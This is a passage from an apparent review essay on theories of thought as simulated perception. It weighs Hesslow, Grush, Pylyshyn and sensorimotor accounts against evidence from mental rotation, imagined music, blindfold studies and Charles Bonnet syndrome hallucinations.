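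These results are good evidence that people predict what will happen next, but they do not show that a separate model makes the predictions. Hesslow's learned links could also lead someone to expect their thumb to be in a certain place, or to anticipate the next part of a basketball shot. However, he does not say how such expectations combine with real sensation, while the Kalman filter describes this mathematically. For example, if experimenters make the feedback from a movement less reliable, people should rely more on their predictions, by an amount that can be calculated from the equation.

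### Is the model in the cerebellum?

Many researchers who believe in forward models place them in the cerebellum. Tanaka, Ishikawa and Kakei (2019), in *Neural Evidence of the Cerebellum as a State Predictor*, analysed recordings from a monkey making wrist movements. They compared 94 fibres carrying signals into the cerebellum, 73 cells carrying signals out and 83 cells in between. The output at one moment predicted the input a little later, as we would expect if the cerebellum contains a forward model. *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* puts this lead at 200 milliseconds, enough to make up for a typical delay in sensory feedback.

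This is some of the most direct evidence for a forward model, but it comes from one monkey. Wrist movements are also fairly smooth, so many signals in the motor system probably contain some information about what the wrist will do next. And because the monkey was moving, the recordings don't show whether the cerebellum makes such predictions when an animal only imagines a movement.

Hesslow accepts that the cerebellum takes part in thinking, but he insists that the brain areas we use to move and perceive run the simulation themselves, rather than a separate system in the cerebellum. Damage to the cerebellum could help settle the matter. If it contains the only model of the body, people with damage to the relevant part should find it hard to imagine movements, even if their motor and sensory cortex are healthy. In a comment on Grush's paper, Reed, Grubb and Winkielman noted that some people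 with a shrunken cerebellum seem to imagine movements normally. Grush replied that the damage may have spared the part that matters, but admitted that he would need more details to be sure.

Hesslow's objection applies less to Grush's account of visual imagery. Grush expects people to use early visual areas when they imagine colours and shapes. One of his main examples is a robot that uses the same units to process camera images and to imagine the results of its movements.

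### Perception as a controlled hallucination

Grush also applies his theory to ordinary perception. He thinks the brain always has an estimate of its surroundings, and the senses only correct it. In his words, "perception is a controlled hallucination process", a phrase he took from Ramesh Jain.

This is also the main idea of predictive processing, a broader group of theories about perception and the brain. In a common version, higher levels of a sensory system predict the activity of lower levels, which send back signals for the errors in those predictions. The brain then revises its predictions to reduce the errors. In the corridor, the prediction is 2.5 m, the error is 0.2 m, and the person perceives the revised estimate of 2.58 m.

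Experiments on eye movement illustrate how predictions can affect what we see. In work that Grush traces back to Hermann von Helmholtz and Ernst Mach, people could not move their eyes. When a flash appeared to one side, where they would normally have looked, the whole scene seemed to jump. The image on the retina had not moved, so a plausible explanation is that the brain had predicted the effect of an eye movement that never happened.

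If predictive processing is right, imagery is the same process as perception, but without correction from the senses. After someone switches off the radio, their auditory system goes on predicting the next notes, but there are no notes to correct it. Grush suggests that dreams work in a similar way.

However, the ears still provide information in a silent room. They can signal quite reliably that there is no music, and this ought to correct the prediction and stop the tune. The same goes for daydreaming with open eyes in a well-lit room, where the formula would give a high K. Grush accepts that the brain must override the formula to produce imagery. He leaves "some executive process" to decide when to do this, and another system to set the emulator's starting state. Hesslow's account has an advantage here, because in it a thought such as "going to Paris" can directly set off the sight of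 the Eiffel Tower.

The mathematics also does not explain why an imagined tune is usually fainter than a real one. With the eyes shut, the walker's estimate of 3.08 m is less certain than the estimate of 2.58 m, but the equation does not make it less vivid. Predictive processing needs a further assumption, perhaps that vividness depends partly on sensory signals.

Hesslow proposes that perception normally begins with a signal from outside, and that the brain later learns to produce similar activity without it. According to predictive processing, the brain produces its own version of the scene from the start, even with the eyes open. Experiments might distinguish the two views, because a correct prediction should leave little error to signal and so reduce some of the activity that a sight or sound normally causes. Recordings of motor signals in sensory cortex may help, but fMRI pools the activity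 of so many cells that it may be hard to separate a weaker error signal from a stronger prediction.

### Does "internal model" explain anything?

Hesslow thinks that "internal model", like "representation", often names an ability without explaining it. Suppose I ask how I know where my hand is in the dark, and someone says my brain has an internal model of my arm. If they can't say more about the model, I have learned little except that my brain can work out where my hand is.

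His objection is fair when people use the term loosely, but it doesn't work against Wolpert and colleagues, who described their model precisely enough that the experiment could have proved it wrong. The model also predicts that people who have lost feeling in their arms should make larger errors the longer a movement lasts, and that people who have lost the forward model should underestimate how far they have moved.

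The equations do not describe how brain cells carry out the calculation. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, still calls it a hypothesis that the brain builds an internal model of how motor commands lead to sensory feedback. The review also notes that the usual mathematics does not specify what different brain regions do, and that researchers have made relatively little effort to learn what the activity they record is for.

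The term "association" can be just as vague. My brain may have learned that pulling my fridge's handle leads to the sight of the shelves, but this does not yet explain what I imagine when I pull the handle of a fridge I have never opened. Hesslow says we combine familiar experiences, but he doesn't say how the brain chooses the right ones.

Hesslow does accept that associations might explain how the brain builds an internal model, as Owen Holland and Rod Goodman suggested. Grush says an emulator could be made in different ways, including as a table of past commands and their results, from which the brain picks the closest match. This is very similar to Hesslow's anticipation, in which a situation and a prepared action together lead to an expected perception, so if a table counts as a model, Hesslow's theory includes one too.

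This also protects Hesslow from one of Grush's best arguments. Grush points out that when we imagine turning a "b" and a "d", we prepare the same twist of the hand but see different results, so the motor command alone cannot produce the image. This is a problem for the view that it can, which Grush attributes to Jeannerod. In Hesslow's account, though, the result depends on both the action and what the person sees at the start.

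Hesslow can also explain Grush's example of phantom limbs. Many people who lose an arm still feel it, and some feel that they can move it. Those who cannot move it were often paralysed in that arm before the amputation. Grush thinks their emulator learned during the paralysis that commands no longer have an effect, although he admits that other cases of paralysis do not fit this pattern. On Hesslow's account, a learned link between preparing a movement and feeling it could also weaken when commands have no effect.

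The argument about representations is also largely about wording. For Grush, something is a representation if a system uses it to stand in for something else. A chess player who tries out moves on a second board uses it to represent the real game. An orange sticker that shows which button to press on an answering machine is useful, but it is not a representation because it does not stand in for anything. By this test, the simulated dark box in Hesslow's account of Tolman's rats is a representation, because the rat responds to it in place of the real box. Hesslow would say that we can explain the rat's behaviour by cause and effect without using the word "representation". Grush does not think anyone inside the head has to interpret the representation, so he can agree with most of this explanation.

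Inconsistent use of the terms "simulation" and "emulation" adds to the confusion. In *Making Sense of Embodiment*, Svensson and Ziemke (2004) use them more or less interchangeably. In *How we remember what we can do*, Declerck (2015) uses "emulation" only for predicting sensory input and "simulation" for predicting events in the world, but Grush's emulators can predict both.

### What kind of model?

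Grush allows that the brain could use a table of past results, but he thinks it more likely has what he calls an articulated model. The model's separate parts represent things like the angle of the elbow and the tension in a muscle, and they affect one another much as those things do in the real arm. Its predictions would probably differ from those of a set of learned links.

Suppose people wear a heavy weight on one wrist, practise reaching straight ahead, and then imagine reaching to the side. If they have an articulated model, they could change its estimate of the arm's weight, which would affect every movement they imagine. If they have only learned what happens when they reach ahead, their imagined reach to the side should change less. People may apply what they have learned to similar movements in either case, so the test would work best with movements very different from the ones they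 practised. Experimenters would also have to make sure that people were not just guessing how a heavy arm should behave, which is a problem in the walking experiments too.

Grush and Hesslow's other main difference concerns things we cannot currently perceive. If a predator is hiding behind a rock, a picture of the scene contains only the rock. Grush thinks the brain can also use a model to keep track of where things are in the space around the body. He calls this model amodal because it does not belong to any one sense. It can include the predator without producing any image of it. Hesslow could say that we prepare to look behind the rock, which sets off activity like that of seeing the predator. If he is right, we might therefore find signs of the predator in visual cortex, whereas Grush's theory does not require any.

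Grush also thinks people can use this kind of model to reason. Suppose a café stands between the bank and the church, and the church stands between the bank and the station. Is the café between the bank and the station? Grush suspects that most of us answer questions like this by imagining positions in space, but that we need to "see" little or nothing to do so.

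## Two views on which thought is not simulated perception

Grush's puzzle about the café and the church suggests that we can do some thinking while picturing little or nothing. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, goes much further in *Mental imagery* (2002). He proposes that even when we reason with images, the brain uses the same format and processes as in any other reasoning, and that only the subject matter differs, because it includes how things look.

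A format is the form in which something holds information. A street map and a list of directions can describe the same route in different formats. Places that are further apart in the town are also further apart on the map, but "two miles" takes up no more room in the list than "one mile". Pylyshyn thinks the format of thought may be more like the list, made up of abstract symbols that do not resemble what they stand for.

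He offers this as a "null hypothesis", to keep until someone produces good evidence against it. He admits that he doesn't believe it in his "heart of hearts", but he thinks nobody has explained how imagery differs from other reasoning without running into serious problems.

### Turning objects in the mind

One famous experiment seems to show that imagining is much more like looking than like using a list. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm-like shape with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object, usually from different angles. The other half showed an object and its mirror image, which could not be turned to match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". Because mirror images have the same parts, nobody could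 answer by spotting a feature that only one object had.

Each person judged 1,600 pairs, and about 97% of the judgments were correct. When matching objects were at the same angle, people took about one second to answer. This time rose almost linearly with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. On average, people seemed to turn the objects at about 60 degrees per second.

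Some matching pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page, like a picture hanging crooked. Others differed by a turn in depth, which changes the shape of the drawing. People took no longer to match the pairs turned in depth, though these should have been harder if people had been comparing flat drawings. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

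According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, the findings also seemed to challenge the idea, then central to cognitive science, that the mind works like a digital computer. A computer can replace one angle with another in a single step, but these people seemed to pass through the angles in between.

Hesslow's hypothesis can explain the result naturally. Preparing to turn an object by hand sets off activity like that caused by seeing it turn, and a larger turn takes longer. But Hesslow calls such experiments "hard to evaluate" and acknowledges that Pylyshyn has other explanations for them.

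### What people know about seeing

Pylyshyn mainly argues against the picture theory, according to which imagining something means inspecting a picture-like object in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* says that most experts and most other people probably accept some version of it. The evidence for it includes an experiment by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, in which people memorised a map of places such as a church and a beach. They then imagined the map, focused on one place, and pressed a button when they could "see" another. The further apart the places were, the longer people took, as if they were moving their attention across a real map.

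Pylyshyn thinks people took longer because they know what it is like to look across a map. He calls this tacit knowledge, because people may be unable to put it into words. Someone who imagines a performance of the *Minute Waltz* in full detail should take about a minute, but only because they know how long the piece lasts, so the time they take is not evidence of how the brain stores music.

Pylyshyn sometimes says that people "simulate" what they would see. He means that they use their knowledge to work out how a real event would go, then make the imagined event go the same way. Unlike Hesslow, he does not mean that they activate their sensory cortex.

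If Pylyshyn is right, distance on an imagined map should not affect how long people take when the task gives them no reason to imagine looking across the map. He and Liam Bannon tested this with a map that had a light at each place. When one light came on, another went off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The distance between the lights did not affect their times. Distance also had no effect when people had to give the compass direction from one place on the imagined map to another.

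These are good reasons not to treat the original result as a measurement of distances in the brain, but they don't show that people used no visual machinery. We can also look from one place to another on a real map without slowly crossing the space between them, especially if a light comes on and attracts our attention. If imagining a map involves some of the same brain activity as seeing one, we might expect people to be able to either cross an imagined map slowly or jump between places on it.

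### Turning one piece at a time

Pylyshyn says that mental rotation is not a good candidate for a simple explanation in terms of tacit knowledge, though people sometimes assume he explains it that way. Response time rises reliably with the angle of rotation, and telling people something new about rotation would probably not remove this effect. Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011) point out that Pylyshyn interpreted his own results as evidence that people solve the task piece by piece.

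That evidence comes from Pylyshyn's *The rate of "mental rotation" of images* (1979). In his experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on how complex the figure was and on what people had to do with it afterwards. He argued that if people turned the whole image at once, a complicated figure should turn as fast as a simple one, just as a complicated photograph turns as fast as a blank sheet of paper.

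Other studies suggest that people do not turn the whole object at once. Pylyshyn cites work by Just and Carpenter, who recorded people's eye movements during the task and found that they looked back and forth between the figures, checking particular features. Hochberg and Gellman found that when simpler figures had obvious landmarks, the angle no longer made a difference. Even Shepard and Metzler's volunteers said they lined up one end of the objects and then saw whether the other ends matched.

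Pylyshyn suggests that working memory is too limited to process the whole object in one step. People may therefore work out how one part would look after a small turn, then repeat this until the objects line up. Larger angles take longer because they need more repetitions. This would work with any format of mental representation, so the linear increase in response time with angle does not show that anything in the brain is picture-like.

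It is also only weak evidence against Hesslow. His chains of simulated actions and perceptions also move in small steps, with each new view leading to the next turn of the hand. A complicated object might slow the chain because it takes longer to perceive. Response times alone are not enough to choose between the two accounts. We also need to know whether the steps take place in sensory and motor cortex, and whether people still get the answer if something disrupts those areas.

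Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002), who support the picture theory, replied that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation, that evidence from the brain is crucial, and that it is unclear what theory Pylyshyn is defending. The last objection is reasonable, since a null hypothesis explains very little about how the abstract format works. But the first is less of a problem for Pylyshyn than it might seem, because he agrees that tacit knowledge cannot explain everything.

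### What if sensory activity is a by-product?

Hesslow does not take a side on whether mental images are picture-like. His hypothesis requires only that sensory cortex become active from within. This answers the objections to the picture theory well, and Pylyshyn himself accepts that imagery and vision may share some mechanisms.

But it does not answer another objection, which Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza put forward in 2008. Suppose someone reads the word "lemon" and their mouth waters. We could measure the saliva, but it comes only after they have understood the word. Mahon and Caramazza argue that sensory and motor activity during thought could be similar. In their view, concepts have an abstract format, and when we use one, activity spreads from it to the sensory and motor areas associated with it. This activity may have no role in the thought itself.

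In *Embodied Cognition and Mirror Neurons*, Caramazza, Anzellotti and colleagues (2014) apply the argument to several well-known findings. In one brain imaging study, Simmons and colleagues found an area that became active both when people told colours apart and when they remembered facts such as that taxis are yellow, and concluded that knowing about colours involves the mechanisms for seeing them. Caramazza and colleagues reply that one area can contain several groups of neurons with different functions. They add that their own view also predicts some overlap, because an abstract concept of yellow would be active both when we see a taxi and when we think about one. The shared area was also further forward in the brain than the areas involved in the earlier stages of colour perception.

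Behaviour is just as hard to interpret. People who have read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky name a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread than if they are folded. They may have understood the sentence by simulating the sight of a flying eagle, or they may have understood it in an abstract format and then thought of a flying eagle by association.

The most informative experiments disrupt activity in part of the brain. Reading a verb such as "kick" can activate motor cortex within 200 milliseconds, and some researchers take this as a sign that the activity is part of understanding the word. Liuba Papeo and colleagues used repeated magnetic pulses to disrupt an area in the left temporal lobe that processes the meaning of verbs. Motor cortex normally responds differently to action verbs than to other verbs, but this difference disappeared after the pulses. Caramazza and colleagues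 conclude that the activity in motor cortex results from the processing of meaning elsewhere in the brain.

This is good evidence about where the activity comes from, but it doesn't show that the activity has no use once it reaches motor cortex. Similarly, cutting the cable between a microphone and a loudspeaker silences the loudspeaker, but that doesn't mean the audience could hear without it. A more direct test is to stimulate motor cortex and see whether people become better or worse at understanding action words. Researchers have tried this, with inconsistent results.

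These studies also concern the meaning of words, while Hesslow is mainly interested in how we anticipate the results of our actions. Even so, the by-product argument applies to his account of Tolman's rats, in which the simulated sight of the dark box causes the fear. On the rival view, the rat has abstract knowledge that the left arm leads to a dangerous place. That knowledge causes the fear and may also activate the visual cortex as a by-product, so we could record the same activity in either case.

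To tell the two accounts apart, experimenters would have to prevent the simulated sight and see which way the rat turns. If the rat can still find its way by touch, Hesslow's account predicts that it should no longer have a reason to avoid the left arm, while the rival account predicts that it should still turn right.

Hesslow comes closest to an answer when he argues that simulated perceptions can act as stimuli. He cites the studies of imagined exercise and imagined pointing errors, and points out that thinking about a traumatic experience can make anyone anxious. These examples show that imagining affects the body and learning, but they do not show that sensory cortex produces these effects. Someone might become anxious because they know what happened to them, and the images might be only a by-product.

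### The dispute today

Recent reviews suggest that neither side has won. Many psychologists who disagree with Pylyshyn support grounded cognition, the view that concepts get their meaning from experiences such as perceiving, acting and feeling. On this view, thinking about an apple partly involves reactivating its colour, its taste and the crunch of biting into it. A main argument for this view is the "symbol grounding problem". If the symbols in our heads refer only to other symbols, like the entries in a dictionary, it is hard to see how any of them could be about real apples.

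Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2024), in *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, describe the traditional approach, which uses abstract symbols, as "more widely accepted" than its embodied rivals. In *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025), the same researchers say that the most widely accepted view is now a hybrid one, in which the brain uses both abstract and experience-based formats, depending on the task. The earlier claim may be about cognitive science as a whole and the later one about research on concepts, but neither paper reports a survey of opinion.

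Although Friedrich and colleagues support grounded cognition themselves, they think research on the format of thought has "reached an impasse". They blame theories that were too detailed for the evidence available and experiments that did not test those theories systematically. They do not try to decide which theory the evidence favours.

A hybrid view would be compatible with Hesslow's more cautious claim that some very important kinds of thinking are simulated interaction with the world, but not with the claim that all thinking is. The symbol grounding problem doesn't establish the stronger claim, because it mainly concerns how concepts get their meaning. We might need to see and taste apples to learn what "apple" means, but it doesn't follow that we must simulate seeing or tasting one every time we use the word.

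### Seeing as something we do

Pylyshyn also doubts that we have a detailed inner picture when we look at a real scene. If two versions of an image alternate on a screen, people often find it very hard to notice a difference between them, even a large one near the centre. Pylyshyn takes this effect, called change blindness, as evidence that we record very little of a scene unless we pay attention to it, although we feel that we see everything in detail.

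The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë drew a more radical conclusion in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). They argued that the brain doesn't need a detailed copy of the scene, because the scene is still there and we can look again whenever we want. We feel we see all of it at once because any detail is available as soon as we look for it. In the same way, someone might think the light in their fridge is always on, because it is on every time they open the door.

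O'Regan and Noë think that seeing is a way of exploring the world that depends on practical knowledge of how sensory input changes when we move. When we walk towards a tree, its image on the retina expands. When we turn our eyes to the left, the image moves across the retina, and when we blink, it disappears for a moment. Blinking doesn't affect sounds, but turning the head changes which ear they reach first. O'Regan and Noë think these differences explain why seeing doesn't feel like hearing, and that it isn't enough to say that one kind of signal goes to visual cortex and the other to auditory cortex.

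They support this with a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita developed for blind people, which turns a camera image into a pattern of touches on the skin. When users controlled the camera themselves, they learned to perceive objects in front of them instead of just feeling something on their skin. The signals still arrived through touch, but they changed with movement in some of the ways visual signals do.

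If this view is right, activity in visual cortex is only one part of seeing a tree. Seeing it also includes the eyes, the person's movements and the tree itself, just as a conversation includes the other person. When I rehearse both sides of a conversation in my head, my brain may do many of the things it does when I talk to a friend, but I am not having half of a real conversation. So even if the brain exactly reproduced the activity that occurs when someone looks at a tree, it would not simply be continuing to perceive.

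Lucia Foglia and O'Regan extended this approach to imagery in 2016. From a sensorimotor point of view, imagining a tree can draw on the same practical knowledge as seeing one, without an inner picture of it. But an imagined tree doesn't disappear when we blink, and it won't attract our attention by suddenly dropping a branch. These differences offer a reason why imagining feels different from seeing, which the equations for combining predictions with sensory input don't provide.

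The curare experiment raises a difficulty, though, because Scott Smith could still hear his colleagues after he had lost all voluntary movement. O'Regan and Noë can say that he still knew how the sounds would change if he turned his head. But he could not turn it, so his perception must have depended on that knowledge rather than on actual movement. The knowledge is presumably in the brain, and it seems very similar to Hesslow's anticipation. If the brain can use it while the body is still, perhaps it can also use it when there is nothing to hear.

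Dreams make the difficulty more obvious, because a dreamer seems to see things while lying still with closed eyes. A defender of the sensorimotor view could say that dreaming only seems like seeing, and point out that a dream's details change easily with no real scene to keep them stable. Or they could accept that practical knowledge is enough to produce an experience like seeing. They would then still disagree with Hesslow about whether to call it perception, but much less about what the brain can do alone.

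### What each view predicts

According to Hesslow's hypothesis, organised activity in sensory cortex can continue when input from the eyes or ears is blocked, along with experiences that resemble seeing or hearing. Pylyshyn's null hypothesis doesn't rule out this activity, but it predicts that people could still think normally if the activity stopped. The sensorimotor view predicts that any experiences would be less stable than real perception and would respond differently to movement. If people without sensory input reported detailed scenes that stayed the same each time they "looked" back, that would be evidence against this view.

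Hesslow's hypothesis predicts that decoding studies will find shared patterns of activity in sensory cortex when people imagine and perceive. If thought has an abstract format, we should still expect some overlap, mostly in areas that represent what an object is and less in areas that first process its edges or colours. Extensive overlap in V1, one of these early areas, would therefore fit Hesslow's view better, although it could still be a by-product of abstract thought. The sensorimotor view makes no firm prediction about the amount of overlap. Its only claim here is that even a perfect match would not make imagining the same as perceiving.

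Some people say that they cannot form mental images, a condition called aphantasia. If thought has an abstract format, they should be able to solve problems like Shepard and Metzler's as long as they know how objects look from different angles, and they might also take longer when the angle is larger. Hesslow's hypothesis predicts that they either find such problems harder or simulate the turning object unconsciously. Proponents of the sensorimotor view have to explain why these people, who see normally and so have all the practical knowledge that seeing requires, cannot use it to imagine.

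## What sensory cortex does when input is blocked

While Scott Smith lay paralysed by curare, his ears and skin kept sending signals to his brain. To test whether perception can continue without input, researchers instead need to observe sensory cortex when the sense that normally supplies it stops sending information. Silence and darkness interrupt input briefly. Blindfolds, eye disease and amputation interrupt it for longer, and sleep reduces it every night.

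People use these cases to support three claims of different strength. The weakest is that sensory cortex stays active. Hardly anyone doubts this, because neurons all over the cortex fire even at rest. A stronger claim is that the activity resembles the pattern a stimulus, such as a face, would produce. The strongest is that the person also has the matching experience, and so sees a face when that pattern appears.

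Hesslow's account of thinking requires at least that sensory cortex can produce activity without input that resembles its activity during perception. Thinking of the fridge's shelves can lead someone to prepare to reach for the milk only if it causes activity similar to what seeing the shelves would cause. To explain why people seem to have an inner world, Hesslow also needs this activity to produce an experience like seeing.

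### Gaps in a song

In a study published in 2005, David Kraemer and colleagues played songs to people in an fMRI scanner and cut the sound for short periods. Auditory cortex was more active during the gaps in familiar songs than in unfamiliar ones. According to Kraemer, people could not help continuing the familiar songs in their heads.

The comparison with unfamiliar songs is important because silence can activate auditory cortex for other reasons. Pierre Fonlupt, Julien Voisin and their team in France found that some of the areas active when people listen to sounds are also active when they listen attentively to silence, according to the Society for Neuroscience press release *The Sounds of Silence* (2006). If Kraemer's volunteers had only been waiting for the music to come back, their auditory cortex might have been active in every gap. The comparison may not remove this problem completely,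 since people might listen harder for the return of a song they know.

Zatorre and Halpern (2005) raise further objections in *Mental Concerts*. An fMRI scanner is very loud, so the gaps were not silent, and the response of auditory cortex to the noise can hide its response to an imagined tune. The response to the music before a gap can also overlap with the response to the gap itself. Kraemer's team also did not check that people were imagining the missing music. Zatorre and Halpern suggest asking people a question they can answer by imagining the tune, such as whether the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is lower than the third.

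Researchers can reduce the problem of scanner noise by spacing out the scans, so that people imagine music while the scanner is quiet. Halpern and colleagues did this in 2004 and still found activity in the right secondary auditory cortex when people imagined the sounds of instruments. Secondary auditory cortex surrounds the primary area, where signals from the ears first reach the cortex. Zatorre and Halpern consider it uncertain whether the primary area takes part. Its position varies from person to person, so activity that seems to come from it may come from neighbouring areas.

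Auditory cortex stays active without sound, but a rise in activity does not show which song someone is imagining. Later EEG work came closer to finding a pattern specific to each song. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes an experiment in which professional musicians listened to Bach melodies or imagined them. Their brain activity while imagining the music was similar to their activity when an expected note did not come while they were listening. Neuroscience News' *Imagined Music and Silence Trigger Similar Brain Activity* adds that there were 21 musicians, and that the researchers could tell from the EEG which piece a musician was imagining. This is good evidence that imagined pieces have distinct patterns, at least in people with unusual musical training. The evidence for the silent moments is weaker, because the signals were of the same type but were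 not shown to identify the missing note.

Surprisingly, the signals during silence and imagined music had the opposite electrical polarity to the signals during real music. Predictive processing might explain this. If the brain normally subtracts the sound it predicts from the sound it receives, then silence should leave only the subtracted prediction. Hesslow's hypothesis does not predict a reversal, since it implies that the activity should resemble that of hearing. But EEG is poor at showing where a signal comes from, so different groups of cells might also have caused the difference.

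### What the visual cortex does in the dark

Visual cortex also produces organised activity by itself. Many cells in V1 respond best to edges at a particular angle, so a vertical edge activates one set of cells and a horizontal edge another. In 2003 Tal Kenet and colleagues reported that spontaneous activity in the visual cortex of cats sometimes formed patterns similar to those that edges produce. This supports the claim that visual cortex can form such patterns without input, but presumably not the claim that experience can occur without input, because the cats were anaesthetised.

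One likely explanation is that cells with similar preferences are connected to each other. When some of them fire, the others tend to fire too, and the resulting activity looks like a response to an edge. *Patterns of ongoing activity and the functional architecture of the primary visual cortex*, a theoretical study, contrasts two ways spontaneous patterns could arise. The cortex might move between several distinct states, each representing some feature of a scene, or it might fluctuate around a single background state. The first possibility is much closer to simulated perception, but in either case activity could briefly resemble a response to an edge.

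Fiser, Chiu and Weliky (2004), in *Small modulation of ongoing cortical dynamics by sensory input during natural vision*, recorded from V1 in awake ferrets of different ages, both in complete darkness and while the animals watched films of natural scenes or random visual noise. The films only slightly changed the correlations between cells (how strongly they tend to fire together), even in mature animals. Fiser and colleagues conclude that visual input mostly triggers and adjusts activity already going on in the cortex.

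This supports Hesslow's view that the machinery of perception can run without a stimulus. But the correlations were also similar for natural scenes and for noise, so we cannot infer much from them about what the ferrets were seeing. The connections between cells might produce the same correlations whatever the animal is looking at, or when it is looking at nothing.

The films did have some specific effects. In the oldest ferrets, activity in the dark had a strong rhythm of four to eight cycles per second, which gave way to faster rhythms during the films. As the animals grew up, the activity a film caused matched the film's structure more closely. These results don't show what, if anything, a ferret experiences in the dark. Studying experience without visual input requires people who can report what they see.

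### Four days in a blindfold

Closing the eyes does not block visual input completely, because some light passes through the eyelids. In young ferrets whose eyes have not yet opened, for example, natural scenes still affect activity in visual cortex.

In *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004) avoided this problem with a blindfold that kept out all light. Thirteen healthy adults wore it for 96 hours, with photographic paper inside to reveal any tampering. They carried a voice recorder and described their thoughts, feelings and perceptions as often as they liked, without knowing what the researchers were looking for.

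Ten of the 13 blindfolded volunteers had visual hallucinations, usually starting between the first and second day. None of the 18 people in the comparison groups, without blindfolds, had any. Some hallucinations were only flashes of light, but others were detailed scenes. One man saw landscapes and ornate marble buildings, and had difficulty walking because of the "obstacles" in his way. A woman saw sunsets so bright that she could "barely look at them". The volunteers knew that what they saw was not real.

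These reports are strong evidence that people can have vivid visual experiences when no light reaches their eyes. They do not show what visual cortex was doing at the time. Merabet and colleagues scanned the volunteers' brains, but nobody reported a hallucination during a scan.

In *Graphical illustration and functional neuroimaging of visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding*, Sireteanu, Oertel and colleagues (2008) studied brain activity during hallucinations in a healthy 37-year-old woman who wore a blindfold for three weeks. In *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that greater activity in visual areas beyond V1 and in the parietal lobes accompanies simple hallucinations after blindfolding. This links the hallucinations to activity in roughly the regions one would expect, but not yet to a specific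 pattern of activity.

Some of the hallucinations in the four-day experiment fit Hesslow's idea of anticipation well. One woman reached for an object and seemed to see her hands and arms move, leaving a trail of light. She then held her hands in front of her face and watched them for several minutes. Another picked up a jug and felt that she was seeing it while she poured herself water. People normally see their hand when they reach for something, and in these cases a similar experience followed the movement in total darkness.

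However, both women really moved, so they could feel where their hands were. That feeling alone, without the preparation to move, might have set off the visual experience. Touch seems to have had this effect on one of the men, who saw a large X soon after feeling five raised dots in the shape of an X. Hesslow's hypothesis allows for this, because one perception can set off another. But it means these cases are not evidence that preparing an action is enough to set off a visual experience.

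### Faces that nobody is looking at

Eye disease can cause similar hallucinations, which may continue for years. In 1758 Charles Lullin, a retired magistrate in Geneva with poor eyesight, kept seeing things that were not there. *The Hallucinating Brain* (ffytche, 2013) lists some of them: girls in yellow silk dancing round the room, a carriage that grew to the size of a house, and a man who appeared every morning smoking a pipe and dressed exactly like Lullin. Lullin's grandson, the philosopher Charles Bonnet, thought that sensations depend on movements in nerve fibres, and that the sensation is the same whether an object or something inside the body starts the movement. Doctors now use the name Charles Bonnet syndrome for hallucinations that follow a loss of sight in people without mental illness or dementia.

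In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues tested something close to Bonnet's idea. Patients with the syndrome lay in an fMRI scanner and pressed a button when a hallucination started or stopped. The active areas corresponded to what the patients saw. An area that responds especially to colour was more active when they hallucinated colours, and an area that responds especially to faces was more active when they hallucinated faces.

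This is much better evidence for the strongest claim than the blindfold experiment, because it links each kind of experience to activity in a particular part of the visual cortex. The link is still fairly rough, since we can't tell from activity in a face area which face someone sees. The researchers also had to use maps of these areas from people with normal sight, because the patients' poor vision made their own hard to map. In a later study of one patient with schizophrenia, researchers could map the visual areas directly and found the same correspondence.

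Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020), in *How do the blind ‘see’?*, more directly compared hallucinating with seeing. They recruited five people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, 11 people who had lost their sight but did not hallucinate, and 13 people with normal sight. Only three of those with the syndrome could report their hallucinations in the scanner. One saw a constant stream of people, animals, houses and patterns, which changed about 124 times in eight minutes. Another saw an unfamiliar man's face. The researchers made films based on the three people's descriptions and showed them to the sighted volunteers.

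The hallucinations and the films activated many of the same areas, from early visual cortex to areas that respond to faces. But the match was weak, with a median correlation of 0.2 between the two patterns of activity, where 1 would be a perfect match. The films were only approximate copies of the hallucinations, and some showed the images much smaller, so a close match was unlikely. Some of the similarity may have come from the act of reporting. When blind people who did not hallucinate spoke or pressed buttons in response to tones, their brain activity had a median correlation of 0.09 with activity during the hallucinations.

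The clearest difference was in when activity rose in early visual cortex. In the sighted volunteers, it rose when an image appeared, while in the people with the syndrome it started to rise, on average, more than two brain scans before they reported a hallucination. This early rise was strongest in the first visual areas and weaker in later ones.

The activity might seem to start early because people were slow to report what they saw. Hahamy and colleagues reply that the three people said they could report hallucinations as quickly as they had once reported real sights. They add that a slow report should make activity seem to start early by about the same amount in all the visual areas, which they did not find. The reply is reasonable, although evidence from three people cannot rule out every kind of delay. The researchers suggest that random activity builds up in early visual cortex until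 it is strong enough to spread to the rest of the visual system, and the person then sees something.

If they are right, the syndrome is good evidence for Hesslow's claim that visual cortex can produce perceptual activity, and a matching experience, without input from the eyes. But the activity seems to start in visual cortex itself, so the syndrome is no evidence for his claim that when we plan or reason, such activity starts with an action that the frontal lobes are preparing.

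The content of the hallucinations does not look much like anticipation either. Hesslow's learned links should produce whatever usually follows a particular action or sight. ffytche cites a survey in which 46 of 60 people with the syndrome found no personal relevance in what they saw. Many patients see grotesque faces with huge eyes or teeth. ffytche argues that such images come from the processes the visual system normally uses to build up a face, not from memories of particular faces.

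### Does lost input explain the hallucinations?

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome are often not completely blind, so leftover vision might be causing some of their hallucinations. This is less likely for the three people who reported hallucinations to Hahamy and colleagues, because all three kept their eyes closed in the scanner and two could not perceive light at all. But in other patients, researchers have found signs that sights or sounds trigger the hallucinations, so there may be more than one cause.

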